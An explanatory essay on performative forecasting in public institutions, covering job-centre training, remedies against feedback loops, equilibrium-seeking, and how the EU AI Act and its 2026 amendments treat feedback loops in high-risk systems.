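The more people a forecast influences, the less the institution can learn about what would have happened otherwise. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off using the example of a job centre in Bavaria. The centre predicts who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time and offers those people training. If the training works, they find jobs sooner, and the centre's new records describe people its forecasts have already affected. The national employment agency then wants to know how well the model would work across Germany, where job seekers would react to it too.

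Suppose 100 people each have a 60 per cent chance of long-term unemployment without training and a 40 per cent chance with it. Training all of them would prevent about 20 cases but leave nobody untrained for comparison. Training 80 would leave 20 people for comparison but prevent only about 16 cases.

Rodemann and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse a model can do in the whole population than in the sample used to train it. In the worst case, people in the sample make the forecasts come true while everyone else makes them false, so the model appears accurate in testing but fails in use. In German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017, the limit rose with the number of people assigned to job training.

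This is an upper limit, and the actual error may be smaller because real job seekers have no reason to behave in the worst possible way. The proofs also assume that the data respond to the model without sudden jumps, which may be wrong if a small change pushes a whole group over a legal cut-off. More encouragingly, retraining on a sample that the forecasts have already changed can sometimes improve the guarantee.

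### What each remedy protects

Some remedies address a specific problem. Randomly assigning judges stops litigants from using forecasts to choose a court, and better payment rules reduce a forecaster's reward for influencing the outcome. More general remedies differ in what they protect.

| Remedy | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Keep forecasts secret | Accuracy, by preventing gaming and panic | The chance to correct or challenge a forecast |
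| Publish only group figures | Individuals, by not singling them out | Detail that people could use in their own cases |
| Add randomness | Stability against opponents, and the ability to measure influence | Equal treatment of identical cases |
| Slow down retraining | People's ability to plan | Time during which mistakes persist |
| Optimise for welfare | The people whom the forecast affects | Agreement on the aim, and possibly trust in the forecast |

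Keeping a forecast secret stops people from adapting to it, but the decision-maker can still act on it. If a judge detains a defendant because of a secret score, the defendant can't point out errors in the score, such as the inclusion of someone else's conviction. This is a decisive objection to secret scores in criminal courts, where defendants should be able to answer the evidence against them. The objection is weaker in tax enforcement, because a taxpayer can dispute what an audit finds without knowing why the authority chose that return.

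Publishing figures for groups instead of individuals gives a forecaster less power over each person. France's ban on judge profiling works partly this way because it permits statistics about courts but not about named judges. The Wisconsin researchers argue that schools could target help just as efficiently using facts about pupils' schools and districts, without scoring each pupil. However, a group figure can be wrong about everyone in the group. If half the claimants in a category have a 20 per cent chance of winning and the rest have an 80 per cent chance, a published figure of 50 per cent may lead people with weak claims to sue and people with strong claims to settle for too little.

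Randomness makes a rule harder to exploit, but someone jailed because of a lottery has a serious complaint. Randomising the information a judge receives instead of the decision, as in Dane County, is easier to defend because the judge still decides every case. This is enough to measure a forecast's influence but not to deter an opponent. In the earlier tax example, the authority had to audit a quarter of returns at random to keep evasion down, which is more than a small experiment would cover.

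Slower retraining can mean waiting longer between updates or changing the model less each time. Waiting only spaces out the swings, but smaller changes can stop them. The pollster whose forecasts kept swinging between about 54 and 80 per cent could stop the swings by always publishing the midpoint between the last forecast and the latest true figure. After a forecast of 80, the next two would be 66.5 and 69.2, close to the correct forecast of 69.1.

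Changing a forecast in smaller steps doesn't help if it is too strongly self-fulfilling. When the forecast chance of a bank run was near 60 per cent, raising it by one point raised the true chance by more than a point, so smaller steps would only slow the forecast's movement away from 60. Delaying updates also keeps bad models in use for longer, such as a risk score that predates a bail reform.

An institution can also accept that its forecasts have influence and choose the model with the best results for people. Fybish and Susnjak describe Donal Khosrowi's contrast between two views. On the "appraisal" view, influence can be good, while on the "mitigation" view, forecasters should predict people's reactions and correct for them. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because appraisal may let values shape a model until it loses credibility, and mitigation may give up benefits.

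A policy meant to help people can leave them worse off. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner discuss research on lending that counts the harm of a default to the borrower as well as to the bank. Suppose repaying a loan raises a credit score by 40 points and defaulting lowers it by 80. If a bank relaxes its standards to help a disadvantaged group, and approves people with a 60 per cent chance of repaying, their scores fall by an average of eight points.

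The main difficulty in an adversarial institution is deciding whose welfare counts, since compensation that helps a claimant costs the defendant money. People may also stop believing a forecast once they know someone chose it for its effects. An institution can reduce this distrust by forecasting honestly and considering welfare when it decides how to act. For example, a school can give an honest estimate of each pupil's chance of graduating and decide separately who should get extra help.

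### Should institutions seek an equilibrium?

De Unánue and Sobrino, drawing on fifteen years of applied work in government, recommend "continuous institutional engagement, not equilibrium-seeking". Equilibrium-seeking, the aim of much of the theory, means looking for a model that will no longer need to change. They argue that any best model is temporary, because staff, rules and data change along with the people it describes. An institution should therefore keep testing its model on cases that postdate its training data, and check whether it does better than current practice. They give the example of a programme to reduce pretrial detention, whose designers compared it with the court's existing rule for setting priorities rather than with an ideal system.

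This is a sensible standard for a first model, but it weakens over time. After ten years, current practice is the previous model, so each version could improve on the last even if all of them did worse than people would have done without software. De Unánue and Sobrino say that once a model is in use, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Randomly withholding forecasts can provide that comparison, at least for some cases, if the institution keeps doing it. Theory also matters under continual revision, because if each revision overshoots, revising more often only makes the swings come faster.

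### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including many for courts and police, but most of them don't apply yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the Act in July to postpone these duties because technical standards and national supervision were not ready.

| Date | Rule for policing and justice |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits |
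| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk systems, originally due on 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities, even if their design has not changed |

The ban does not cover tools that help a human assess someone's involvement in a crime on the basis of objective, verifiable facts, or software that forecasts only where crime will happen, such as PredPol. The high-risk list includes police tools that assess whether someone will reoffend, and tools that help judicial authorities interpret facts and apply the law. It does not include tools that law firms or insurers use to forecast rulings for their own purposes, although those forecasts can affect which cases reach a judge.

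Article 15 of the AI Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), explicitly covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove, or at least minimise, the risk that biased outputs will distort the data the system later takes in, and must deal with any loops that remain.

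This duty covers only part of the problem. It does not apply to a score that a company trains once and never updates, even if the score leads to detention that makes people more likely to reoffend. A company that trains a new version each year on records shaped by the last one might argue that the duty does not apply because no single version continues to learn. The duty also concerns data fed back into a system, so it may not cover a forecast that changes people's lives without biasing those data.

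Other duties would make influence easier to study. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and their providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Human overseers must be able to disregard the system's output, and the system's design must help them stay aware of the risk of over-relying on it. But none of these provisions on accuracy, logs and oversight explicitly requires anyone to measure how forecasts change outcomes, and six months of logs would be too short to study reoffending over two years.

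Developers also have no agreed technical test for whether they have reduced a feedback loop enough. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.
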